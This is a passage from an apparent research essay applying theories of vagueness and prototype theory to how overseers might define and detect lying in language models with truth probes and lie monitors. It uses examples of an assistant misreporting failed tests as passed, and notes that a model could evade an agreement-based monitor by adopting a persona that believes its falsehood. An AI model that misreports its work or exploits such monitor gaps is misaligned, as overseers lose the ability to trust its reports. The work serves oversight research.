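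A conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), objects that several incompatible sets of beliefs and goals may fit a system equally well even if we assume it is rational. A thought log would then depend on the interpreter's earlier choices. Beliefs and goals can compensate for each other. A woman who orders mushroom soup may want soup, or she may want a saucer of mud and believe that ordering soup will get her one. A model that writes "All 200 passed" may believe this and want to inform the user, or believe it is false and want to deceive. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, argues more generally that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can explain any behaviour, so we need some standard of what a rational agent ought to believe.

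Chalmers's standard is too weak to help much here. He expects AI psychology to differ from ours in many ways, but still to follow the principle that an agent does what it believes will get it what it wants. The woman who wants mud follows that principle too, so it doesn't rule out cases like hers. Lewis ruled them out with a principle of charity: other things being equal, attribute to a person the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who had lived that person's life. It is hard to say what would be reasonable for someone who had lived a language model's life, and an overseer checking for deception can't assume that the model means well.

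Even so, evidence from inside a model can settle more than the objection implies. Suppose one structure correlates with the number of failed tests over thousands of inputs, and changing it changes how the model repairs the code. It would then be unreasonable to insist that the model believes every test passed. Such evidence won't remove every alternative, but it can let an interpreter distinguish a lie from a mistake without relying on taste. The interpreter still needs a way to decide which structure's correlations and effects to count.

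### Do all capable learners find the same concepts?

That decision would be easier if every capable learner arrived at the same concepts. The researcher John Wentworth calls a version of this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a physical system make no difference to anything far away. For many purposes, the temperature and pressure of a gas are as useful as the position of every molecule. Any learner that tries to predict the world, whether a person or a neural network, therefore has a reason to track such summaries.

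In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell proved a theorem, in *Natural Latents*, about when two learners' concepts must line up. Suppose the learners make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, L and M. Assume two things:

- Once we know L, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- We can work out M from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Then L determines M. When L is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, but the value of M computed from X₁ must still always equal the value computed from X₂. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so M has just one possible value for each value of L. If both variables satisfy both conditions, each determines the other, and the learners have the same concept in different forms. The theorem also covers cases where the conditions hold only approximately.

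The country a city is in comes close to meeting the conditions. We can usually identify it from a road sign or a car's number plate, and once we know the country, seeing the sign barely helps us predict the plate. Honesty fits the conditions badly because we can't tell from one honest reply whether the next will be honest, particularly if the user asks for role-play in between. The theorem therefore gives us some reason to expect learners to share the concept of a city's country, but much less reason to expect them to share the concept of honesty.

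In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola argued that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from pictures. They expected this because a network that has to do many tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from, a larger network is more likely to find a good one, and training favours simple solutions. To test the idea, they compared which items different models represent as similar. Better language models matched image models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They left open whether this reflected weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

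Later evidence is mixed. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and Morris translated between the spaces of different text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a list of numbers. They used no matched examples, yet the translated lists had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones. This would hardly be possible if the two spaces had unrelated shapes. Bao and colleagues' finding that truth probes transfer better in more capable models also fits the hypothesis.

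However, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić reported that common measures of similarity between networks rise with network size even when there is no real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but models still matched in which items were close neighbours. That is enough for two models to place "honest" near "truthful", but a direction that separates honest from dishonest replies on every subject depends on the overall geometry. Results can also depend on the method, since two sparse autoencoders can find different features even in the same model.

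Any convergence between models may also come from similarities in how they are made, rather than from the structure of reality. Most language models learn from overlapping text and use similar architectures, and their developers keep whatever performs well on the same tests. The text describes the world at a human scale and reflects human interests. A learner that knew only about molecules would have no use for the concept of a country, since countries exist because people have drawn borders and agreed to recognize them.

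A shared source in human writing helps somewhat when the goal is to find a human concept. A model that learned "honesty" from billions of human sentences is more likely to match our use of the word than one that worked it out from physics. But this also means that convergence depends on the data, so we have less reason to expect it to last as developers train models more on rewards for completing tasks and less on human writing. Convergence also wouldn't make the word refer to a single structure. If every capable model had the same five truth directions, an overseer would still have five candidates in each model.

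## Supervaluationism and acceptable readings

An overseer with several candidates for "honesty" may not have to choose between them. Some statements about honesty will be true whichever candidate we pick, and the overseer could rely on those while leaving the rest open. Supervaluationism, a leading theory of vagueness, makes this idea precise. Fine (1975) gave the classic account in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, and Keefe (2000) defended a version of it in *Theories of Vagueness*.

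### Truth on every precisification

Fine invents a word to show what vagueness is. A whole number is "nice" if it is greater than 15, and not nice if it is less than 13. The definition doesn't cover 13, 14 and 15, so they are borderline cases. Studying the number 14 more closely won't settle whether it is nice, because the word's meaning is incomplete.

A precisification completes the meaning by deciding every borderline case. We could decide three numbers in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. Suppose we also require that any number larger than a nice number is nice. Then only four ways are admissible: the nice numbers start at 13, 14, 15 or 16. The theory has three rules:

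- A sentence is true if it is true on every admissible precisification.
- It is false if it is false on every admissible precisification.
- Otherwise it is neither true nor false.

So "17 is nice" is true and "12 is nice" is false. "14 is nice" is neither, because it is true if the nice numbers start at 13 or 14 and false if they start at 15 or 16.

"14 is nice or 14 is not nice" is true on all four precisifications, so it is true. The same holds for every sentence of the form "p or not p", because each precisification makes one half true, though not always the same half. Fine compares this with an ambiguous sentence. If John has gone fishing, "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true whether "bank" means a riverbank or a place that keeps money, although neither half is true in both senses. Fine admits that the result is counter-intuitive for vague words, but thinks the alternatives are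 worse.

The rule about larger numbers is what Fine calls a penumbral connection, a logical relation that holds even among borderline cases. The rule makes "if 14 is nice, so is 15" true. Without it, all eight precisifications would be admissible. On two of them, 14 is nice and 15 isn't, so the sentence would be neither true nor false.

Fine's main argument against adding a third truth value, "indefinite", also rests on penumbral connections. A blob might be on the border between pink and red and also be a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and red" is then false, since nothing can be both, while "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite. Both sentences join two indefinite parts with "and", so no rule based only on the truth values of the parts can get both right. Precisifications give both results, because some make the blob pink and small but none makes it pink and red.

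Fine shows that only this account of truth meets four conditions: ordinary logic applies once every word is precise; making words more precise never overturns a settled verdict; we can always continue until every word is completely precise; and we can settle any unsettled sentence either way.

The most doubtful condition is that we can make every word completely precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness notes that a complete precisification may contain a long run of arbitrary verdicts that nobody could remember or express as a rule. A complete precisification of "honest" would need a verdict on every possible reply, and many of these verdicts would be as arbitrary as the entries in a codebook. Penumbral connections exclude some combinations of verdicts. For example, if a reply that hides ten failed tests counts as honest, an otherwise similar reply that hides five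 must count as honest too.

### Words that refer partly to several things

Field's *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) made a similar proposal about what words refer to. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, no fact determined whether Newtonian physicists used "mass" for rest mass or relativistic mass, and the word partially referred to both.

An object with a rest mass of 1 kilogram that moves at 60 per cent of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. "Its mass is at least 1 kilogram" is true of both quantities, so a Newtonian who said this would have said something true. "Its mass is the same for every observer" is true only of rest mass, and "its momentum is its mass times its velocity" is true only of relativistic mass. Newtonians believed both of these last two statements. On a view like Field's, each is neither true nor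 false, but their conjunction is false because no single quantity makes both true.

Field's and Fine's ideas extend easily to neural networks. Suppose "the honesty direction" partially refers to both the best detector, (2, 0.5), and the difference of means, (2, 2), from the earlier example. An engineer who says that the honesty direction is the best possible detector and that adding it raises the model's own honesty score makes the same kind of mistake as the Newtonians. Each claim is true of only one of the two directions, so each is neither true nor false, but their conjunction is false because neither direction fits both claims.

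If "mass" always referred to rest mass because rest mass is more natural, as Williams suggests, every such sentence would have a truth value. Field's view leaves some of them without one, but it doesn't require one direction to be more natural than the other, and nobody has shown that either is.

### Three readings of "the model lied"

"The model lied" could mean that the model said something false, that it contradicted its default belief, or that it contradicted its persona's belief. Consider three cases:

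- An assistant finds that 20 of 200 tests failed and reports that all of them passed.
- A user asks the model to play a flat-earther, and it states that the Earth is flat.
- An assistant gives a wrong date that it learned in training and consistently repeats.

In the cases without role-play, the persona is the ordinary assistant, so the persona's belief is the default belief. The last two columns of the table show the results of Fine's rules, first with all three readings and then without the reading "said something false".

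| Case | Said something false | Contradicted default belief | Contradicted persona's belief | Verdict on all three readings | Verdict without "said something false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of a known fact | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lied | Lied |
| Role-played flat-earther | Yes | Yes | No | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Honest mistake | Yes | No | No | Unsettled | Did not lie |

We should exclude "said something false" as a reading of "lied". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many*, a precisification is admissible only if it keeps every determinately true sentence true and every determinately false one false. "People who make honest mistakes have not lied" is clearly true, and this reading makes it false. "Said something false" is a good reading of "was inaccurate", so an overseer who worries mainly about misinformation should use "inaccurate" instead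 of "lied".

Some philosophers think that a lie must be false as well as insincere. That suggests another reading, on which the model lied if it said something false and contradicted its default belief. This gives the same verdicts as the default-belief reading in all three cases. But if an assistant believes that a treaty dates from 1912, tells a user 1913 in order to mislead them, and happens to be right, it lied on the default-belief reading and not on the new one. If both readings are admissible, it is unsettled whether the assistant lied.

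To apply the test for admissibility, we must already know which sentences are clearly true. An overseer can't use it to decide whether role-play is lying, because that is one of the unclear cases. *Supervaluationism and Its Logics* (Varzi, 2007) quotes Michael Dummett's remark that deciding what is admissible is where the "hard work" comes in.

The theory is still useful for checking training data, because a precisification must interpret a word the same way throughout. Von Klinski and colleagues label a flat-earther's "the Earth is flat" as a lie, while Ying and colleagues would label "Paris is in Japan" as honest if the model was playing a dishonest person. Pooling the two datasets would require a reading that gives both labels, and none of the three in the table does. Both statements are false and contradict the default belief, so a reading based on either feature would give them the same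 label. The persona reading would reverse the labels, since the flat-earther is sincere and the dishonest character presumably knows where Paris is.

### One honesty direction, but none in particular

If five directions have an equal claim to be the honesty direction, there seem to be either five honesty directions or none. Philosophers have a similar puzzle about clouds. Even when there is only one cloud in the sky, it has no sharp edge, so millions of slightly different collections of droplets have an equal claim to be that cloud.

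Supervaluationists reply that each acceptable way of making "cloud" precise picks out exactly one collection, though different ways pick out different collections. "There is exactly one cloud" is therefore true, while "this collection is the cloud" is neither true nor false for any of the leading candidates. The same holds for names, and *Supervaluationism about Vague Names Cannot Account for Statements about Those Names* (Heagren, 2024) gives the example of Everest. Everest is entirely in Asia wherever we draw its boundary, but it is exactly 12 miles wide only for some boundaries.

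In the example with two numbers per activation, several directions detected honesty well and also raised the model's own honesty score. Suppose there are three admissible ways to weigh detection against steering, which select the directions (2, 1.2), (2, 1.35) and (2, 1.5). These directions have AUROCs of about 0.926, 0.921 and 0.915, and adding them raises the honesty score by 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 respectively.

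| Statement | (2, 1.2) | (2, 1.35) | (2, 1.5) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is exactly one honesty direction | True | True | True | True |
| Adding the honesty direction raises the score | True | True | True | True |
| The honesty direction has an AUROC of at least 0.92 | True | True | False | Neither |
| The honesty direction is (2, 1.2) | True | False | False | Neither |
| The honesty direction is the best possible detector | False | False | False | False |

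An overseer could therefore assert that the honesty direction raises the score without deciding which direction it is.

The candidates can differ more than these do. Lewis describes a man called Fred whose house has an attached garage. It is unclear whether the garage is part of the house, and the house with the garage is quite different from the house without it, but Fred still has exactly one house. So the theory could also apply to truth directions at right angles to one another.

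The comparison with clouds is also weaker in another way. We were sure that there was one cloud before we thought about droplets, so every acceptable precisification has to preserve that count. Nobody has a similar reason to be sure that a model has exactly one honesty direction. On one reasonable reading, every direction that passes some test is an honesty direction, so there are many. On another, honesty is a relation between what a model believes and what it asserts, so there may be none. If both readings are admissible, "there is exactly one honesty direction" is neither true nor false. The result in the table depends on the assumption that every precisification selects a single best candidate.

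Heagren objects that supervaluationists can't explain two obvious truths together: that "Everest" refers to Everest, and that "Everest" is a vague name. If each precisification gives the name one precise referent, the name isn't vague on any precisification. If the name stays vague on each precisification, "the referent of 'Everest'" doesn't pick out the same precise object as "Everest".

A supervaluationist could answer with the word "definitely", which Fine uses to compare precisifications. A name is vague if there is nothing to which it definitely refers. On every precisification, "Everest" refers to one chunk of rock, but it doesn't *definitely* refer to that chunk, because it refers to a different one on another precisification. In the same way, an overseer could consistently hold that "the honesty direction" refers to the honesty direction and that there is no direction to which it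 definitely refers.

### Requiring every reading to agree

The obvious way to build a lie monitor based on this theory is to train one probe for each admissible reading and report a lie only if every probe detects one. This avoids accusations that depend on a disputed reading, but it misses more lies.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 replies, 100 of them lies on every reading and 900 honest on every reading. Each of three probes flags 90 of the lies and 45 of the honest replies, and their errors are independent. If the overseer raises an alarm only when all three probes flag a reply, the monitor catches about 73 per cent of the lies (0.9³) and flags almost none of the honest replies. If one probe is enough to raise an alarm, the monitor catches nearly every lie but also flags about 128 honest replies. This second policy matches subvaluationism, a rival theory on which a sentence is true if it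 is true on at least one precisification.

These misses are probe errors, not effects of vagueness. A probe often misclassifies cases under its own reading, which a precisification never does, so disagreement between probes doesn't prove that a case is borderline. Many of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested failed when a prompt required square brackets, although brackets don't make it unclear whether 7 + 6 is 11.

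Even perfect probes would systematically miss some cases. If the overseer accepts both the default-belief reading and the persona reading, the probes will give conflicting results for every false statement that a sincere character makes. A monitor that reports a statement only when both probes flag it would therefore never report the flat-earther, and a model could avoid detection by adopting a character who believes the falsehood it tells. An overseer could act automatically only when the probes agree and send the other cases to a person, but that person would still need a policy on role-play.

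The result also depends on when the overseer checks for agreement between readings. Suppose the flat-earther first tells a friend that the Earth is flat and then, to avoid ridicule, tells a stranger that it is round. The model lied only to the friend on the default-belief reading, and only to the stranger on the persona reading. "The model lied exactly once" is true on both readings, although it is unsettled which reply was the lie. A monitor that requires agreement on each reply would report nothing. A better monitor would let each probe judge the whole conversation and then combine the verdicts.

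If admissible readings disagree about whether the model lied, that doesn't show that the model was honest. On the usual version of the theory, "the model lied" implies "the model definitely lied", because both require the model to have lied on every admissible reading. Ordinary logic would then let us infer "the model did not lie" from "the model did not definitely lie". Supervaluationists have to reject that inference, because in unsettled cases the premise is true but the conclusion isn't. Varzi prefers to test an argument within each admissible reading separately. On that test, "the model lied" doesn't imply "the model definitely lied", so ordinary logic gives no reason to make that inference.

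### Consistency as a penumbral connection

Some penumbral connections come from logic and hold for every subject. For example, a statement and its negation can't both be true, whatever "true" means for a model. Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt used this constraint in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) to look for truth in a model without using labels.

They turned each question into a pair of texts, one for each answer, such as "Is Paris in France? Yes" and "Is Paris in France? No". A probe gives each text a score between 0 and 1. If p⁺ is the score for "Yes" and p⁻ the score for "No", training minimizes the average of

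loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the scores add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by scoring every text 0.5, so the second term penalizes it unless one of the two scores is near 0. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. Two scores of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, and scores of 1 and 0 have a loss of 0.

Before training the probe, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and did the same for "No", so that the probe could not simply detect which answer a text contained. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4 per cent more accurate than asking the models directly. They argued that few other features in a language model were likely to be as consistent as truth.

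Farquhar, Varma and colleagues replied in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that many other features satisfy the same consistency condition. They proved that for any way of sorting the questions into two groups, some probe that answers "Yes" for one group and "No" for the other has a loss of zero. With ten questions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of answers. Only one matches the truth, and another gets every answer wrong.

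This also happened in their experiments. They added the word "banana" or "shed" at random to film reviews and looked for a probe that would classify each review as positive or negative. The method often found a probe that tracked the added word instead. Such a probe can be perfectly consistent if it labels reviews with "banana" positive and reviews with "shed" negative. When the researchers added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe tended to predict her opinion rather than whether the review was positive.

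The proof shows only that suitable scores exist, and a linear probe can produce them only if the model's activations contain the right information. But the experiments show that the problem also arises in practice. An overseer should also expect to find features like Alice's opinion, because a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own.

On Fine's theory, consistency is not enough because a precisification has to get the clear cases right as well as respect penumbral connections. If all we knew about "nice" was that larger numbers are at least as nice as smaller ones, we would know little about what it means. Labels for some clear cases would rule out the reversed probe and the probe that follows "banana". They wouldn't settle whether a probe should follow the default assistant's beliefs or the persona's, because both sets of beliefs are consistent and agree on cases without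 role-play.

The second term of the loss creates another problem for a vague word like "honest", because it pushes the probe towards a confident verdict on every pair, even for replies such as "practically all of them passed". A probe with zero loss therefore behaves like a single complete precisification. An overseer trying to learn which verdicts are settled would need to compare several such probes.

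### Disputes about what is admissible

Nobody has a precise list of the admissible readings of "lied". "Admissible" is itself vague, so there will be borderline cases of borderline cases. In Fine's example, Herbert is a borderline case of a bald man, and his friend James has slightly fewer hairs. It may be unclear whether James is also a borderline case or is clearly bald.

Fine deals with this by considering several sets of precisifications instead of one. Suppose one overseer accepts only the default-belief and persona readings, while another also accepts the reading on which a lie must both contradict the default belief and be false. Both will count the flat-earther as a borderline case of lying. Only the second will say the same of the assistant that tries to mislead a user and accidentally gives the right date, so it is unsettled whether that case is borderline.

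Keefe similarly treats "admissible" as one more vague word. Weatherson (2003), in *Review of "Theories of Vagueness"*, objects that on every way of making "admissible" precise, there is exactly one set of admissible precisifications. By Keefe's own rules, it is then true that there is exactly one such set, so there is a sharp line between settled and unsettled cases. This is a serious objection to the claim that supervaluationism gets rid of sharp lines, but it matters less to an overseer, who has to draw some line anyway. Fine mentions the cautious option of treating anything that looks at all like a borderline case as a clear borderline case. An overseer who did this would accept every reading with a reasonable defence, and would have to send more replies to a person.

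Jerry Fodor and Ernie LePore also object that having borderline cases is part of the meaning of "small", so a word without any can't mean "small", and we can't learn about our vague word by studying precise ones. By the same argument, a probe with a sharp threshold would not detect honesty. One of Varzi's replies is that the ways we could make a word precise are already part of its meaning. Fine compares a vague word to an unfinished picture with notes in the margin on how to complete it. This reply seems right about "lied", because people who argue over whether role-play is lying usually appeal to what they already believe about lying, such as that actors don't lie when they say their lines.

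The most common complaint about supervaluationism is that it makes some existence claims true without making any instance of them true. Every way of making "nice" precise gives a smallest nice number, but no number is the smallest on all of them. Similarly, as the number of failed tests rises from 0 to 100, "practically all of them passed" must stop being honest at some point, but no particular failure is definitely that point.

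Lewis replied that we already accept such claims elsewhere. For example, I can owe you a horse without owing you any particular horse. Fine adds that we resist these claims partly because which instance is true changes with the precisification. The horse analogy shows that the claims are coherent, but they can still mislead. Someone who reads "there is exactly one honesty direction" in a safety report will probably assume that the researchers have found it. An overseer who relies on supervaluationism should add that no direction is definitely the honesty direction.

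### Hidden boundaries and degrees of truth

Epistemicists hold that even borderline statements have a truth value. There is a largest number of failures at which "practically all of them passed" is still honest, they think, but nobody can know what it is. Timothy Williamson, the best-known epistemicist, argues that knowledge requires a margin for error. If the limit were 12 failures and we believed that a reply hiding 12 was honest, we would be right only by luck, because we couldn't distinguish it from a reply hiding 13. The exact boundary depends on how very many people use the word "honest", which makes it as hard to predict as the weather months ahead.

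An epistemicist overseer can treat uncertainty about which reading is correct like any other uncertainty. Suppose the overseer gives the default-belief reading a 30 per cent chance of being correct and considers missing a lie ten times as bad as a false alarm. The expected loss is then 0.3 × 10 = 3 for ignoring the flat-earther and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for flagging the reply, so the overseer should flag it. Supervaluationism has no such probabilities, because it holds that there is no hidden fact about which reading is correct.

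Keefe objects that epistemicists can't explain how our use of a word selects one exact boundary. Weatherson reasonably replies that supervaluationists don't explain how use selects a set of precisifications either. Keefe's stronger objection is that if there were a hidden boundary, we would expect people at least to wonder where it is, but hardly anyone does.

Epistemicism is even harder to believe about directions in a model. Small differences in how people use "honest" would have to determine which of many nearly identical directions is the honesty direction, in a network most speakers have never heard of. Williamson also holds that a proposition is false if nothing makes it true. So if nothing makes it true of any candidate, such as (2, 1.2), that it is the honesty direction, then the model has no honesty direction.

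Other philosophers replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Probes also produce scores in this range, but a score of 0.5 usually reflects uncertainty about a label rather than a degree of truth. For example, a probe can give 0.5 to a clear lie.

The usual rules for degrees of truth also give bad results. "A and B" gets the lower of the two degrees, "A or B" gets the higher, and "not A" gets 1 minus the degree of A. In the earlier example, the flat-earther told a friend that the Earth is flat and a stranger that it is round. Say that "the first reply was a lie" and "the second reply was a lie" are each true to degree 0.5. "Exactly one reply was a lie" means that the first was a lie and the second wasn't, or the reverse. Each half gets 0.5, so the whole statement gets 0.5, although it is true on both readings. Keefe adds that if no fact settles whether a statement is true,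 it is hard to see what could make it true to degree 0.314 exactly.

A better version scores a sentence by the share of precisifications on which it is true. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science models "tall" as "taller than t", where the threshold t follows a normal distribution with a mean of 180 centimetres and a standard deviation of 5. Someone 185 centimetres tall is then tall on about 84 per cent of the thresholds. "Exactly one reply was a lie" scores a full 1, because it is true on every reading. But the overseer would have to decide how much weight each reading deserves, and readings of "lied" have no natural distribution, whereas heights might have one. The typicality of a lie is a separate question, because a clear lie can be unusual.

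Fine has since abandoned supervaluationism. In *Vagueness: A Global Approach* (2020), he argues that vagueness belongs to a range of cases and that no single case is borderline by itself. On this view, we can deny that there is a sharp cut-off anywhere between 0 and 100 failures without calling any number a borderline case. This avoids the odd claim that there is a last honest reply. However, Williamson's review of the book shows that the new logic blocks some ordinary reasoning. An overseer who knows that two reports can't both be honest, and that one of them is, can't use Fine's logic to conclude that the other is not honest.

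## Prototype theory and typical cases

Prototype theorists study a vague word by starting from its clearest cases, whereas supervaluationists ask where its boundary could go. Most people find a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, even though they know that both are birds. According to prototype theory, we decide what belongs to a category by comparing things with its prototype, the category's typical or average member.

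Geeraerts (2006), in *Prototype Theory*, traces the theory to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's research in the 1970s. Rosch asked people how good an example of its category each item was, using 48 items in 1973 and 552 in 1975. They rated oranges as very typical fruit and squashes as much less typical. Typicality also affects classification. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, gives the example that people are slower and less reliable at classifying eels as fish than they are with trout.

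These results are hard to explain on the older view that a concept is a definition, a list of conditions that all its members and nothing else meet. If an eel and a trout both meet the conditions for being a fish, the definition doesn't explain why one would be harder to classify. For many concepts, nobody has found such a list. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was "game". Football, Go and Tetris may have no defining feature in common, but each resembles some other games, as members of a family resemble one another in different ways.

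Atypical items are often borderline cases as well. *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (Misra and Rayz, 2021) describes a 1978 experiment in which people sorted items into categories twice, a few weeks apart. They often changed their minds about borderline cases, such as whether a tomato is a fruit.

### What makes a good example of a lie

The linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay applied the theory to lying in *Prototype Semantics: The English Word Lie* (1981). They proposed that a prototypical lie has three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. A statement with only one or two of these could still be a lie, but a poorer example of one.

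To test this, Coleman and Kay wrote eight stories, one for each combination of elements, and asked whether the speaker in each had lied. Respondents answered "a lie", "not a lie" or "I can't say", and said how sure they were that most other people would agree. Coleman and Kay combined the two answers into a score from 1 (very sure it was not a lie) to 7 (very sure it was), with 4 for "I can't say". They used the answers of 67 native speakers of American English recruited at a Californian university.

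*A Cross-Cultural Investigation of the Conception of Lie* (Adha, 2023) reprints the stories and compares the original scores with those from later studies. The table gives the averages for English and for Adha's Indonesian and Mandarin versions, which changed some names and details.

| Story | False | Believed false | Meant to deceive | English | Indonesian | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
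| Moe has eaten a cake and denies it | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6.96 | 6.89 | 6.42 |
| Katerina pretends to be ill to avoid a test, but really has measles | No | Yes | Yes | 5.16 | 3.27 | 5.45 |
| A guest politely calls a dismal party terrific | Yes | Yes | No | 4.70 | 5.25 | 4.42 |
| A sports fan calls in sick on the day of a match, but really has food poisoning | No | Yes | No | 4.61 | 1.63 | 2.57 |
| A boy going to play pool tells his mother he is "going by the candy store", not knowing that it has moved | Yes | No | Yes | 3.66 | 5.05 | 5.56 |
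| Mary's boyfriend asks if she has seen her ex this week. She says he has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she saw him last night | No | No | Yes | 3.48 | 3.22 | 3.26 |
| A nurse mixes up two charts and names the wrong operation | Yes | No | No | 2.97 | 4.59 | 5.44 |
| John truthfully says that someone else stepped on a golf ball | No | No | No | 1.06 | 1.24 | 1.90 |

In 19 pairs of stories, one story has all the elements of the other and at least one more. *「嘘」のプロトタイプ意味論* (2016), a post on the Japanese history-of-English blog hellog〜英語史ブログ, reports Coleman and Kay's conclusion that in all 19 pairs, most respondents gave the higher score to the story with more elements. The result was statistically significant in 18 pairs. Believing the statement false mattered most, then intending to deceive, then actual falsity.

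We can estimate how much each element mattered by comparing the average score of the four stories that have it with the average of the four that don't. English speakers' scores rise by about 2.6 points when the character believes the statement is false, 1.5 when the character intends to deceive and 1.0 when the statement is actually false. If we start from 1.6 and add the points for whichever elements are present, we get within about half a point of the real average for every story. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, so it could in principle imitate these judgements well if the model represents each of the three elements along a direction.

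Under the most widely accepted definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, a lie is a statement that the speaker doesn't believe, made with the intention that someone else will believe it. By this definition, only Moe and Katerina lied. But respondents scored the polite guest and the sports fan almost as highly as Katerina. A defender of the definition could fairly object to the sports fan example, since most people who call in sick want their boss to believe them. The polite guest is a better counterexample, because the guest is described as not expecting to convince anyone.

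The scores in the middle of the scale are hard to interpret. An average of 4 could mean that everyone was unsure, or that half the respondents were very sure the statement was a lie and half were very sure it wasn't. In the second case, each person might have a strict definition of "lie", but the definitions would differ. Coleman and Kay's averages are therefore good evidence that all three elements matter to English speakers as a group, but weaker evidence that any one speaker treats lying as a matter of degree.

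Cooney asked people to what degree they considered a statement a lie when it misled by taking something false for granted. An assistant would make such a statement if it wrote "after I fixed the last failing test" when several tests were still failing. The ratings formed a continuous range and were lower for statements that took the falsehood for granted less strongly. This is more direct evidence that people treat lying as a matter of degree, although the question itself may have encouraged graded answers, since people usually give a degree when asked for one.

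Several of an overseer's difficult cases combine the same elements as one of the stories. If an assistant says "I ran the tests and 180 passed" to hide 20 failures, its statement is like Mary's answer, which English speakers scored at 3.48. If it gives a wrong date that it learned in training, that is like the nurse's mistake (2.97). If it tries to mislead a user about a treaty but accidentally gives the right date, its reply is like Katerina's (5.16). Role-play at the user's request is closest to the guest's compliment (4.70), if we count the default belief as what the model believes. We can use these scores to rank the cases without choosing a single reading of "lied".

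### Disagreement about falsity

Speakers of some other languages weigh the elements differently. *Indonesians do not believe in lying* (Adha 2020) reports that belief matters most to speakers of Arabic, Spanish, Hungarian and Russian, as it does to speakers of English, but that falsity mattered most to the 102 Indonesian respondents. By the same calculation as before, falsity adds 3.1 points for the Indonesians, intent 1.4 and belief 0.7. For the 81 Mandarin speakers, the figures are 2.2, 1.6 and 0.7.

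English speakers mostly thought the nurse's honest mistake was not a lie, whereas the average Mandarin rating was well on the "lie" side of the scale. One Indonesian respondent explained that the nurse had pretended to know the answer. Adha suggests that the serious consequences of the mistake may also have raised the Indonesian score.

Adha concludes that Western philosophers were ethnocentric to define lying by the speaker's belief. But *bohong* and "lie" may instead name two overlapping concepts, since an Indonesian dictionary defines *bohong* as not in accordance with the actual thing, without mentioning belief. The difference could affect a probe. Scherbakov and colleagues average stories in five languages to get one direction, and if a story generator uses each language's word in its typical way, the average could mix several concepts. These concepts would be hard to tell apart in stories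 like Moe's, which contain all three elements.

Researchers also disagree about how much falsity matters to whether English speakers call a statement a lie. In 2015 the philosophers Angelo and John Turri told people about a man who tries to mislead federal agents about where a friend is, but accidentally tells them the truth. Respondents could answer that he tried to lie and did, or that he tried to lie but only thought he had. Only 10 per cent said that he had lied. Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann thought that the wording had pushed people towards the second answer. When they added "although what he said turned out to be true" to the first option and a similar phrase to the second, 58 per cent said that he had lied. When they didn't draw attention to the truth of the statement, 81 per cent did.

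Turri and Turri, in *Lying, Fast and Slow*, tried simpler questions. In one story, Samantha thinks a colleague is taking an extra coffee break but tells the boss that he is meeting a client. Participants called such a statement a lie in 90 per cent of trials when it was false and 59 per cent when it happened to be true. They also took about a fifth of a second longer to call the true statement a lie. When other participants had to think for at least 30 seconds before answering, the figures were 94 and 58 per cent.

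Turri and Turri consider several explanations and tentatively prefer the view that the concept of lying is a prototype with falsity as a central element. Falsity would then be typical of lies and important to them but not strictly necessary, as flight is for birds. They also mention that people may have several concepts of lying, some of which require falsity. That would explain why so many people disagree about the same story and why small changes in wording have such large effects.

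A list of elements may also leave out the setting. *The definition of lie* (Sweetser, 2012) argues that the meaning of "lie" depends on cultural models of how people exchange information. A guest's thanks after a party are a courtesy, and hosts don't normally rely on them to learn how the evening went. This could explain why the compliment is a poor example of a lie despite being false and insincere. It also suggests that a user who asks for a villain's speech changes the kind of exchange taking place, which none of the three elements quite captures.

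### Class averages as prototypes

Probes based on the difference of means already work much as prototype theory describes. Suppose μ_lie is the average activation for lies and μ_honest the average for honest replies, and treat these as the two prototypes. We classify a new activation h as a lie if it is closer to μ_lie:

|h − μ_lie|² < |h − μ_honest|²

Multiplying out both sides gives |h|² on each, which cancels:

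|μ_lie|² − 2h·μ_lie < |μ_honest|² − 2h·μ_honest

Rearranging gives

h·(μ_lie − μ_honest) > (|μ_lie|² − |μ_honest|²) / 2

The left side is the activation's score along the difference of means, and the right side is a fixed cut-off, the score of the point halfway between the two averages. Choosing the nearer average is therefore the same as comparing the activation's score with that cut-off.

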